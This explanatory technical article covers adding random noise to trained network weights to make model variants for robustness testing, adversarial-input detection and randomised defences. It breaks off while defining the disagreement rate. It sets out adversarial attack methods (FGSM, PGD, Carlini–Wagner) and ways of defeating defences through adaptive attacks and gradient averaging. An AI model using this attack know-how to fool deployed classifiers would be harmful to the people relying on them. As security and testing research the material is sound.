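# Adding random noise to trained network weights to create model variants for robustness testing

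## What the technique is and the ideas it rests on

Adding random noise to the weights of a trained neural network produces many slightly different models with very little computation. The tester copies a trained classifier and adds small pseudo-random numbers to the copy's weights, using a generator with a recorded seed so that anyone can rebuild the same copy. The tester repeats this with other seeds, then runs the same inputs through the original and the copies and compares their labels. Each copy is a *variant* of the original (software-testing researchers call it a mutant), the added numbers are the *weight noise*, and two models *disagree* on an input when they give it different labels. If the noise is small, the variants agree on most inputs. The few on which they disagree are useful because they tend to be inputs where the original model's label was already fragile.

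### Weights, scores and labels

A neural network is a chain of layers, each consisting of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors on a collection of labelled examples, and afterwards they stay fixed. Even small networks have many weights. In *DeepMutation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a version of the digit-recognition network LeNet-5 that had 107,786 adjustable parameters. It correctly labelled 97.0% of its test images, which came from MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Many of the early experiments use MNIST or CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and cats.

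The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, the *score* (or logit). A function called softmax usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities, without changing their order. The label is the class with the highest score, and the *margin* is that score minus the second-highest. Suppose the scores for a picture of a 4 are 9.1 for "4", 8.7 for "9", and much lower for every other digit, so the margin is 0.4. Weight noise that lowers the first score by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.2 produces a variant that labels the picture "9". If the margin had been 5, the same noise would not have changed the label.

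An MNIST image consists of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a space with 784 axes. The network divides that space into regions, one or more for each label. The surfaces between regions, where the top two scores tie, are the *decision boundaries*. Changing the weights shifts these boundaries a little. Points far from any boundary keep their labels, but some points near a boundary end up on the other side of it and get a different label. Ma and colleagues illustrate their method with this geometric picture, and most explanations of why variants disagree start from it.

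### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Weight noise moves the model's decision boundary, whereas an attacker usually leaves the boundary fixed and changes the input. An *adversarial example* is an input altered within a stated limit so that the model mislabels it, although the correct label has not changed. Without the limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

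Two measures of the size of a change to an image are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a typical limit for CIFAR-10 lets every pixel change by up to 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Turning one pixel from black to white gives an L2 distance of 1, and so does changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by about 0.036 each. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use both and caution that no such distance perfectly matches what people see.

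*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple sum of products to explain why small input changes can have a large effect. Suppose a score is $w^\top x$, with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. Changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. No input changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the effect grows with the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights have similar magnitudes, the typical effect of random changes is about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is about 55 times smaller for a CIFAR-10 image.

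This gap between random and worst-case change matters throughout the subject because weight noise is random, while attackers choose their changes. Goodfellow and colleagues measured a version of the gap on MNIST. A network trained in the ordinary way mislabelled 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training on images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, whereas training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

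An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. A *white-box* attacker can read the architecture and the weights. A *black-box* attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, or must work from a different model. If the deployed system uses random numbers, a white-box attacker conventionally knows their distribution but not the specific values drawn.

With the weights in hand, an attacker can compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel so as to increase the model's error fastest. Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ does on input $x$ with correct label $y$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

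$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and, after each one, pulls the result back inside the allowed set around the original image, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack from many random points near the same image and kept reaching similar loss values. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD, which became a standard test of robustness.

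The attack of Carlini and Wagner, usually C&W for short, turns the problem around and searches for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the score for class $i$ and a binary search sets the constant $c$. With $\kappa = 0$ the second term vanishes as soon as the wrong label catches up with the others, so the result sits just across the decision boundary. A larger $\kappa$ demands a wrong label with a margin of that size. The difference matters a good deal for any method that looks for fragile labels, since an attacker can choose how fragile the wrong label will be.

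### Transfer, masked gradients and adaptive attacks

*Transfer* occurs when an adversarial example made on one model also works on another. Black-box attackers can use it by training a substitute model, making adversarial examples on it, and submitting them to the real target. In MNIST experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, examples made on an ordinary network caused an error rate of 19.6% on an adversarially trained one, and examples made on the adversarially trained network caused an error rate of 40.9% on the ordinary one. Those networks were trained separately. Variants of a single network share nearly everything, so one would expect examples to usually transfer among them and any failure to transfer to need an explanation.

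A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. A defence called defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then succeeded against it on every image they tried. This is an example of *gradient masking*, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven depended on masked gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part.

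Gradient masking matters here because randomness can cause it. If a network draws fresh noise for every query, the gradient from a single draw can mislead an attack. Attackers can respond by averaging gradients over many draws. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows the effect of randomness on a recent system with random image pre-processing. The system's loss, plotted against changes to the input, is full of spikes and small dips, but it becomes much smoother when the random choices are held fixed. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that defences which inject noise into a network often owe most of their apparent robustness to obscured gradients. They also constructed a counterexample to a popular five-point test for obscured gradients, so passing the test does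 not rule them out.

This is why researchers call for *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence or detector they must defeat. Such attacks are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose evaluations had already attempted adaptive attacks. They concluded that designing these attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

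### Two ideas from software testing

Testers were comparing versions of a program long before this technique existed. They can easily generate a million test inputs, but working out the correct output for each is hard, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes a way around it that came from McKeeman's work on compilers, the programs that translate source code into something a computer can run. The tester runs the same test through several C compilers and investigates if one result differs from the rest. Two differing results can both be acceptable, since the C standard leaves some behaviour open. If every compiler has the same bug, the results match and the comparison misses it.

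*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied *differential testing* to neural networks, comparing separately trained models for the same task instead of compilers. Its method follows gradients to alter an input until the models disagree. One error it exposed was in a driving network that correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

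Making variants with weight noise takes much less compute than training separate models. However, a variant inherits what the original learned, including its mistakes, so agreement among variants is weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement among independent models. Disagreement is also harder to interpret. If an image has one correct label and two models label it differently, at least one is wrong, but the error may well be the variant's, because the added noise has damaged it.

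The second idea is to damage a program on purpose. In *mutation testing*, which goes back to the 1970s, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, and plants one small fault in each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The tests that the original passes then run on every mutant, and a test that fails on a mutant is said to kill it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out any that behave identically to the original. Killing 40 out of 50 gives a score of 0.8, and the ten survivors indicate what kinds of fault the tests would miss. Unlike differential testing, which uses disagreement between programs to learn about the programs, mutation testing uses it to evaluate the tests.

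Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, point out that classical mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write code close to the correct version, so small faults are realistic, and that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complicated ones. Neither assumption has an obvious meaning for neural networks, where an optimiser produces the "program" and no one can specify the correct version. Panichella and Liem accept that changing a trained model fits the classical scheme better than changing its training data does, but doubt that all such changes resemble faults that training could produce. Ma and colleagues had already said that their mutations were meant to measure test data, not to imitate human errors. That seems a fair answer for some purposes, such as using noise to probe how near an input lies to a decision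 boundary, but testing whether a test set would catch real faults requires realistic mutations.

### From noisy layers to mutated weights

Research on adversarial examples first used noise inside networks as a possible defense. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) added Gaussian noise to the input and the hidden layers' outputs, left the weights unchanged, and averaged the predictions over 20 runs. They hoped the noise would move adversarial inputs out of the network's blind spots, which they assumed were small. On a convolutional MNIST network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 recovered more than 35% of the adversarial examples and slightly reduced accuracy on clean inputs. The error on adversarial inputs stayed far above the error on clean ones, and they concluded that the blind spots were relatively large.

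In 2018, two parallel proposals from software testing, MuNN and DeepMutation, introduced the idea of changing a trained network's weights. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists the five kinds of mutation in MuNN, by Shen and colleagues, one of which changes weight values. DeepMutation had eight that act on a trained model, including Gaussian Fuzzing, which replaces a weight with a random value centred on the old one. *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) used mutation to detect attacks, but it perturbed the input image. Later detectors applied the noise to the weights instead.

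*Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (2026) still uses Gaussian Fuzzing, among other operators, to generate mutants. The main attraction is speed. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, cite a comparison on LeNet-5 in which mutation analysis took under 49 minutes with altered copies of a trained model and more than 123 hours with a tool that retrains every mutant. They had earlier found that retrained mutants were more like real faults. However, *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025) cites evidence that mutants made by altering a trained model correlate strongly with the ability to detect faults and are more sensitive to the strength of a test set than retrained ones.

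TensorMutation tries to achieve both by using a second neural network to predict how a training fault would have changed the weights. On twelve cases of real faults, its mutants behaved significantly more like the faulty models than mutants from DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation, did. They were not significantly better than random weight changes of the same overall size. A test on twelve cases could easily miss a modest difference, but the result gives little reason to reject plain noise.

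Researchers use weight-noise variants in four ways. The first is to detect adversarial inputs, by flagging an input when an unusually large share of the variants change its label. The second is to construct new adversarial examples, by searching for altered inputs on which the variants disagree. The third is to measure the quality of a test set, by counting how many variants can be distinguished from the original model using the test set. The fourth is to deploy the variants as a defence, answering each query with a randomly perturbed model or with a vote among several, which is known as a *randomised defence*.

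## Adding the noise: formulas, scale and seeds

Every use of the technique starts by changing the weights of a copy of the network. Researchers do this in at least five ways, and the resulting variants are not interchangeable. A noise scale from one paper is hard to interpret without its formula, and even with the formula it may not suit another network.

### The recipes

The simplest recipe adds noise of the same size to every weight. The tester draws an independent number for each weight $w_i$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and computes

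$$w'_i = w_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, call this L+, adapting the name from L\*, Gu and Rigazio's label for noise in the input and hidden layers. Potdevin and colleagues found the description of L\* ambiguous and put the hidden-layer noise on the weights, partly because that was easy to implement. L+ is their version of L\* without the input noise.

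The same paper proposes noise in proportion to each weight:

$$w'_i \sim \mathcal{N}\left(w_i, (\lambda w_i)^2\right), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad w'_i = w_i(1 + \lambda z_i), \quad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Their RPENN (Randomly Perturbed Ensemble Neural Networks) defence uses this noise to make $m$ variants and combines their answers. With $m = 1$ it is a single variant. They changed the noise because some weights in a network can be orders of magnitude larger than others, so equal noise may badly disturb the small ones and hardly affect the large ones. Proportional noise also keeps a weight of exactly zero at zero, so if a network was pruned by setting weights to zero, the pruned connections stay removed, whereas equal noise restores them.

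DeepMutation++ also multiplies, but it changes only a random share $\rho$ of the weights and then clips the results:

$$w' = \mathrm{clip}\left(w(1 + \epsilon),\, -1,\, 1\right), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MUFF*, object to two features of this formula. If $\epsilon$ falls below −1, the weight changes sign, which can alter the network drastically. They guess that the clipping is there to prevent extreme weights, but it may restrict the change so much that no test can distinguish the mutant from the original. Sign changes essentially never happen at $\sigma = 0.1$, but they affect about 2% of the chosen weights at 0.5 and about 16% at 1. Clipping can also make a change too large, since a chosen weight of 1.5 drops to 1 even if its noise is zero.

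A fourth recipe comes from *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018). It picks a share $\gamma$ of the network's parameters at random, discards their old values, and replaces each with a draw from $\mathcal{N}(\mu, s^2)$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the parameters in its layer. The share $\gamma$ sets the noise scale. The paper used 1%, 3% and 5% on a small MNIST network and 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7% on a larger CIFAR-10 network.

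The last recipe works on the digits of the stored number. A computer stores a weight as a sign, a power of two and a string of binary digits called the mantissa. *Defending neural networks by randomizing model weights* (2023), a US patent, describes a circuit that computes

$$\tilde{w} = \mathrm{trunc}(w, l) + Y$$

where $\mathrm{trunc}(w, l)$ cuts off (or rounds away) the last $l$ digits of the mantissa and $Y$ is a pseudo-random number that fills the gap. $Y$ can follow a uniform, Gaussian or Laplacian distribution, and the patent lists options from a single bit up to 12. It illustrates the idea in decimal. A weight of 1.2372 keeps its 1.23 and receives two random digits, becoming 1.2312 in one copy, 1.2345 in another and 1.2329 in a third.

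### One name for several operations

"Gaussian fuzzing" means different things in different papers. In the original version by Ma and colleagues, it meant sampling 1% of the weights and redrawing each from $\mathcal{N}(w, \sigma^2)$, with the same noise scale for every sampled weight. In DeepMutation++ it means multiplying and clipping. Wang and colleagues kept the name and one-line description used by Ma and colleagues, but their pseudocode redraws the weight from the layer's distribution. *MUTEN* (2023), which uses variants to attack networks, describes Gaussian fuzzing as adding noise to selected weights. Two papers can therefore report the same operator at the same setting even though the networks were changed in quite different ways, and only the pseudocode or the program will show the difference.

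We can compare the recipes by applying them to two weights, 0.5 and 0.001, from a layer whose weights have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. For recipes that change only a share of the weights, we assume both are in that share.

| Recipe | Setting | Effect on 0.5 | Effect on 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | σ = 0.00047 | typically 0.1% | typically 47% |
| Proportional noise | λ = 0.03 | typically 3% | typically 3% |
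| Multiply and clip | σ = 0.03 | typically 3% (no clipping) | typically 3% |
| Redraw from the layer | mean 0, s.d. 0.1 | new value, usually between −0.2 and 0.2 | new value, usually between −0.2 and 0.2 |
| Randomise the last two of four decimals | Y from 0 to 0.0099 | up to 2% | up to 890% |
| Randomise the last 12 of 23 mantissa bits | uniform | up to 0.05% | up to 0.05% |

Redrawing changes a single weight far more than the other methods do. The weight of 0.5 lies five standard deviations from the layer's mean, so its new value will almost certainly be much smaller, and the network may lose an important connection. The weight of 0.001 typically grows about a hundredfold in magnitude. Either weight has a roughly even chance of changing sign. Because these changes are so large, the shares of weights redrawn in that recipe have to be very small.

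The two bottom rows differ although both follow the patent. Its decimal example fixes the number of decimal places, so the change has the same absolute size for every weight. The circuit changes binary mantissa digits but not the exponent, so its change is roughly proportional to the weight. The size of the change also depends on the number format. In the usual 32-bit format, randomising 12 bits moves a weight by at most 0.05%, far less than proportional noise with $\lambda = 0.03$. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the mantissa has only seven stored bits, and randomising two of them can move a weight by more than 2%.

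### Why absolute noise has no fixed meaning

Two networks that compute the same function can tolerate different amounts of equal noise, so a tolerance of, say, $\sigma = 0.001$ depends on how the weights are scaled as well as on the function. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive factor $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$ too. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) shows that multiplying the weights of one layer by any $\alpha > 0$ and dividing those of the next by $\alpha$ therefore gives exactly the same function. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) gives the version for many layers, in which the scaling factors need only multiply to one.

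The noise does not cancel in the same way. Write a two-layer network without biases as $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$, rescale it, and add noise $N_2$ to the second layer:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}W_2 + N_2\right)\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha W_1 x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x) + \alpha N_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the same noise disturbs the scores ten times as much as it did before the rescaling. Small noise on the first layer has about a tenth of its former effect, because the second layer now shrinks it. So two networks can give identical scores on every input while their variants at the same $\sigma$ behave very differently. Comparing two networks at equal $\sigma$ may show only how each distributes its scale over the layers.

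Proportional noise avoids the problem. Since $\alpha w(1 + \lambda z) = \alpha \cdot w(1 + \lambda z)$, adding noise after rescaling gives the same weights as rescaling after adding noise. With the same seed, the variants of the original and rescaled networks therefore compute the same function, apart from rounding. Clipping can break this match, because a layer scaled up by ten may have many weights beyond 1. Redrawing preserves the match when a whole layer is rescaled, since the layer's mean and standard deviation scale with its weights. It can fail when a single hidden neuron is rescaled by multiplying its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing ones, because this changes the layer's standard deviation without changing the network's function.

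Another approach scales the noise to a group of weights. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, study analog chips, which store weights as electrical conductances and so perturb them unintentionally. They scale the noise by the largest weight in each filter (the set of weights that computes one output channel) and argue that simple rescaling then cannot reduce its effect. That argument requires the standard deviation to grow in proportion to the largest weight, but their formula puts the largest weight in the variance, so anyone reusing the recipe should check whether the code scales the standard deviation or the variance. The noise can also be large relative to small weights. In a filter that contains both example weights, 0.5 and 0.001, noise at 2% of the largest has a standard deviation of 0.01, ten times the smaller weight.

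Whichever formula is used, the effect of a given noise scale can also depend on how the network was trained. In their measurements, an ordinary ResNet-18, a common image classifier, labelled 79.3% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly without noise (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes). Its accuracy fell to 77.2%, 72.0% and 56.2% at noise scales of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. The same architecture trained with weight noise of 0.06 had an accuracy of 71.0% at the 0.05 scale.

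### Scales for VGG19, and why the MNIST values failed

Potdevin and colleagues give some of the few published settings for a large image classifier. They used VGG19, which has 19 layers of weights, and the 50,000 validation photographs of the 2012 ImageNet challenge. They discarded every photograph that VGG19 labelled wrongly, which left 35,104, so an accuracy of 99% in their results means the perturbed network still labelled 99% of the remaining photographs correctly.

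They chose the settings that did best against the most troublesome of six attacks while staying above this floor. These were $\sigma = 4.71 \times 10^{-4}$ for equal noise and $\lambda = 0.03$ for a single variant with proportional noise. Lowering the floor to 98% allowed $\sigma = 8.29 \times 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. Voting among variants tolerates more noise, and for this they selected $\lambda = 0.05$ with seven variants at the 99% floor and $\lambda = 0.11$ with 63 variants at 98%. Beyond $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy on ordinary images fell below 50%.

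Potdevin and colleagues first tried the values of $\sigma$ that Gu and Rigazio had used on small MNIST networks, between 0.01 and 0.5, but these performed poorly on VGG19. One possible reason is that Gu and Rigazio may not have tuned those values for weights, since their description does not make clear whether they added the noise to the weights. Another is probably the size of the weights, though Potdevin and colleagues do not argue this.

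If a neuron adds up $n$ products and its inputs have a typical size $r$, independent noise on its weights disturbs the sum by about $\sigma r \sqrt{n}$. A neuron in the second fully connected layer of LeNet-5, the small MNIST network, adds up 120 products. A neuron in VGG19's later convolutional layers adds up 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608, so the same $\sigma$ disturbs each sum about six times as much.

The weights also tend to be smaller where $n$ is large. A common initialization rule for ReLU networks gives the weights a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.13 for 120 inputs and 0.021 for 4,608. If training preserves the weights' order of magnitude, noise of 0.1 is somewhat smaller than a typical weight in the small network and about five times a typical weight in the large one. By the same rough measure, the $\sigma$ that worked on VGG19 is about 2% of a typical weight, which is close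 to the proportional setting that met the same accuracy floor, $\lambda = 0.03$.

The L\* results show the same problem with units. L\* uses one $\sigma$ for both pixels and weights, and its selected settings were identical to those of L+. Pixel values in this set-up span about 255 units, so noise of 0.0005 has almost no effect on them. When Potdevin and colleagues perturbed only the input, the selected standard deviation at the 99% floor was 2.46, about 5,000 times larger.

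Searching for the right noise scale for a new network is better than copying a number from another paper. The patent describes a sensible way to do this, starting with very small noise, measuring accuracy on ordinary data, and increasing the noise until accuracy drops below a chosen threshold. Its claims set the threshold at 90% correct outputs, and the description lists alternatives from 99% down to 75%.

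### Noise in large language models

Rescaling affects language models too. Most of them are transformers, which use an attention mechanism that multiplies the outputs of a query matrix $Q$ by those of a key matrix $K$ to compute how strongly one word influences another. Doubling $Q$ and halving $K$ leaves the product unchanged. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) identifies several such pairs of matrices in transformers.

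*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method for comparing models under exactly this change, $Q' = aQ$ and $K' = K/a$, and separately under weight noise. For the noise it uses

$$W' = W + \gamma\,\mathrm{std}(W)\,Z, \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

so each matrix receives noise in proportion to the spread of its own weights. This withstands the rescaling of whole matrices, but weights within a matrix still all get the same amount. In the example layer, $\gamma = 0.03$ gives noise of 0.003, which is 0.6% of the larger weight and three times the smaller one. The experiment also draws $Z$ only once and reuses it at every noise strength. That is a good habit, because any difference between two strengths then comes from the strength and not from a different draw.

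In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) instead add equal noise to all the weights, writing a variant of a language model as $\theta' = \theta + \sigma \cdot \epsilon(s)$, where $\theta$ is the original weights, $\sigma$ is the noise scale and $\epsilon(s)$ is the noise generated from seed $s$. They searched for variants that do better than the original at particular tasks, with $\sigma$ between 0.001 and 0.003. At a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.001, improved variants were more common for larger models. They also compared 500 variants of each of several Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. None of the variants of the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, matched or beat the original, whereas 64% did for the model with 32 billion. Gan and Isola attribute the trend to what larger models have learned. The same $\sigma$ is a larger relative change for smaller weights,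 so differences in weight size between the models could also explain some of the trend. Repeating the comparison with noise scaled to each matrix would help to separate the two explanations.

Storing weights in low precision may round away much of the noise added to the largest ones. Gan and Isola ran their models in bfloat16, where neighbouring representable numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. If a program adds noise of standard deviation 0.001 to a weight of 0.6 and stores the sum in this format, rounding returns the weight to its old value about 95% of the time. Near 0.02 the spacing is about 0.0001, so most of the noise survives. Comparing the stored weights before and after adding noise will show how many changed.

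### Which parameters to change

The tester must also decide which parameters to perturb, and published practice varies. RPENN perturbs the biases along with the weights. Wang and colleagues choose which parameters to perturb from all those in the network. The patent allows noise in some or all of the hidden layers. In an experiment with a model that answers questions about pictures, Gan and Isola perturbed the language part but not the image-processing part.

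Whether and how to add noise to biases should be decided separately from the weights. Weights are multiplied by inputs and biases are not, so the same amount of noise affects the output differently. Noise scaled in proportion to each parameter's value leaves zero biases unchanged, and some networks have many zero biases.

Normalisation layers need more care. They shift and rescale the signals inside a network to a standard range, then multiply them by a learned gain and add a learned offset. A gain is often near 1 and applies to a whole channel, so changing it affects every signal in that channel. Batch normalisation, a common type in image classifiers, also stores a running average and a running variance for each channel. Adding the same amount of noise to these as to other parameters can push a small variance below zero, which leads to the square root of a negative number and makes the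 network's output unusable. It is safest to leave the stored statistics unchanged and to perturb gains and offsets only in a separate experiment.

Adding noise only to particular layers can help with diagnosis by showing where a label is sensitive. However, variants with noise in the last layer alone share the same internal features and differ only in how they weight them. A complete description of any variant includes a list of the perturbed parameters as well as the noise scale.

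### Seeds and reproducibility

Because the seed fixes the noise, a tester can store a variant as a seed and a noise scale. A language model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes 14 gigabytes, so 50 variants would take 700 gigabytes, while 50 seeds and scales fit in a few lines of text. Gan and Isola store variants this way and rebuild each one from its seed when they need it. Older tools save the variants themselves. Ma and colleagues wrote every mutant to disk as a complete model file, and the documented command-line options for DeepMutation++ include a folder for saving mutants but no seed. Its settings for recurrent networks also list a default standard deviation of 0.0 for Gaussian fuzzing. By its formula, that would leave the weights unchanged apart from clipping, so the user has to set a value.

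Rebuilding a variant requires more than the seed. A program usually draws the noise for all layers from one sequence, so visiting the layers in a different order, or skipping the biases, gives every later weight a different noise value. Deriving a separate seed for each layer from its name removes this dependence. The record should also include the formula, number format, random number generator and software library version.

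Building each variant from an untouched copy of the original weights is safer than adding noise in place and subtracting it afterwards. Because of rounding, subtraction does not always restore the old weights exactly, and the errors can build up over many variants, especially in a 16-bit format.

If the variants serve as a defence, the need for secrecy makes results harder to reproduce. In the patent, the model's owner keeps the seed secret, and the circuit may draw new noise each time it loads the network or at intervals. An outside tester then cannot rebuild the exact model that gave a particular answer unless the owner logs the seeds privately.

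The same seed may yield different noise on a processor and on a graphics card, because their random number generators can differ. Generating all the noise on the processor and then copying it over usually solves this, and comparing checksums of the finished weights shows whether they match. Even with identical weights, two machines may add the same products in a different order and round differently. This changes the scores very slightly, which can change the label when an input's top two scores are nearly tied. Variants also tend to disagree on these inputs, so the tester should run the unmodified network on both machines and count the label changes before attributing any disagreement to the noise.

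## Checking that the variants are accurate and different from one another

Before using a set of variants, a tester should check that each one is still accurate and that they differ from one another. If there is too little noise, every copy gives the same labels as the original, and the tester learns no more from 500 copies than from one model. If there is too much, the copies mislabel ordinary images, and their disagreement mostly reflects damage from the noise.

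These checks pull against each other. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. If the original has error rate $e$ and the variant has error rate $e'$, their disagreement rate $d$ on the same inputs satisfies

$$|e' - e| \le d \le e + e'$$

The LeNet-5 network that Ma and colleagues trained had an error rate of 3.0%. A variant with the same error rate can disagree with it on at most 6% of the test images, and may not disagree at all. A variant with an error rate of 12.7% disagrees on between 9.7% and 15.7% of them. A variant can disagree on more than 6% of the images only if it makes more errors than the original network.

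### The accuracy filter

Wang and colleagues keep only variants with at least 90% of the original's accuracy on test data, so that the decision boundary does not move too far. This has become the usual filter. Because the threshold is relative, its strictness depends on the original's accuracy. For LeNet-5 the minimum is 87.3%, which allows more than four times as many errors as the original made, while a model with 60% accuracy has a minimum of 54%, which allows only 15% more errors.

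Kim and colleagues point out that such a threshold is hard to set by hand. It may reject every variant or accept only variants that no test can distinguish from the original. They also applied the same operator to one MNIST model in two separate random draws, and the accuracies of the two mutants differed by 44 percentage points. That operator inverts neuron outputs, which is more drastic than adding noise to weights, but the gap is still a good reason to measure every variant instead of one per noise scale.

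The images used for filtering should be separate from those in the later experiment. Otherwise the filter favours variants that happen to do well on the images under study. It is also useful to record the share of variants rejected, because if only one in twenty passes, the ones that pass are unusual draws and conclusions about them do not apply to the noise in general.

Overall accuracy can also hide the loss of a whole class, which is a more serious weakness. Suppose a classifier labels 97% of images correctly in each of ten equally common classes, and a variant gets every image of one class wrong but matches the original on the rest. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 97% = 87.3%, exactly at the floor, so it passes. It will disagree with the original on nearly every image of the lost class, however far those images were from the original decision boundary. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a variant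 could lose a hundred classes and still pass.

The best evidence that damage can be this uneven comes from pruning. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) removed the smallest 80% of the weights in each layer of a network that recognises types of internet traffic. Accuracy fell by 16 points, and 17 of the 34 classes suffered material damage. A 90% filter would have rejected this model, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't show that half the classes were affected. In the earlier studies of image classifiers that Biswas reviews, the damage was closer to the kind a filter would miss, because overall accuracy held up while a few classes and some unusual images bore most of the loss. None of this work used random noise, so it shows that uneven damage can occur but not how common it is among weight-noise variants.

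Biswas's test for damage is easy to adapt. It uses recall, the share of a class's examples that the model labels correctly. A class counts as damaged if its recall falls by at least 10 percentage points and by more than two standard deviations of its recall across separately trained originals. A tester with only one original can't calculate that standard deviation, but must at least allow for sampling error. If a class has a true accuracy of 80%, its accuracy measured on 50 images has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), another pruning study, illustrates the problem with sets this small. The change in per-class accuracy from fine-tuning alone was about as large as the further change from pruning 70% of the weights. MNIST has about 1,000 test images per digit, which makes a class-by-class filter much more reliable.

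Some broken variants may be easy to repair. Biswas traced the collapse to wrong running averages in the first normalisation layer. Recomputing them on unlabelled training data, without changing any weights, recovered most of the lost per-class performance. Weight noise also shifts the signals that reach normalisation layers, so the same repair is worth trying on variants that fail the filter. If it helps, it should become a standard step for all variants, including those that passed without it.

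### Measuring how different the variants are

A variant can match the original model's accuracy but give different labels, because it can correct some of the original's errors while making a similar number of new ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared language models with copies compressed by pruning weights or storing them with fewer digits. Accuracy mostly stayed within 1%, yet one 4-bit method changed 8 to 16% of the answers on MMLU, a hard exam-style benchmark, and 3 to 6% on the easier PIQA. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found the same effect in vision models, where 8-bit conversions that preserved accuracy changed 2.4 to 4.1% of labels.

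The disagreement rate measures this directly. For models $f$ and $g$ and $N$ inputs, it is

$$d(f, g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq g(x_i)]$$

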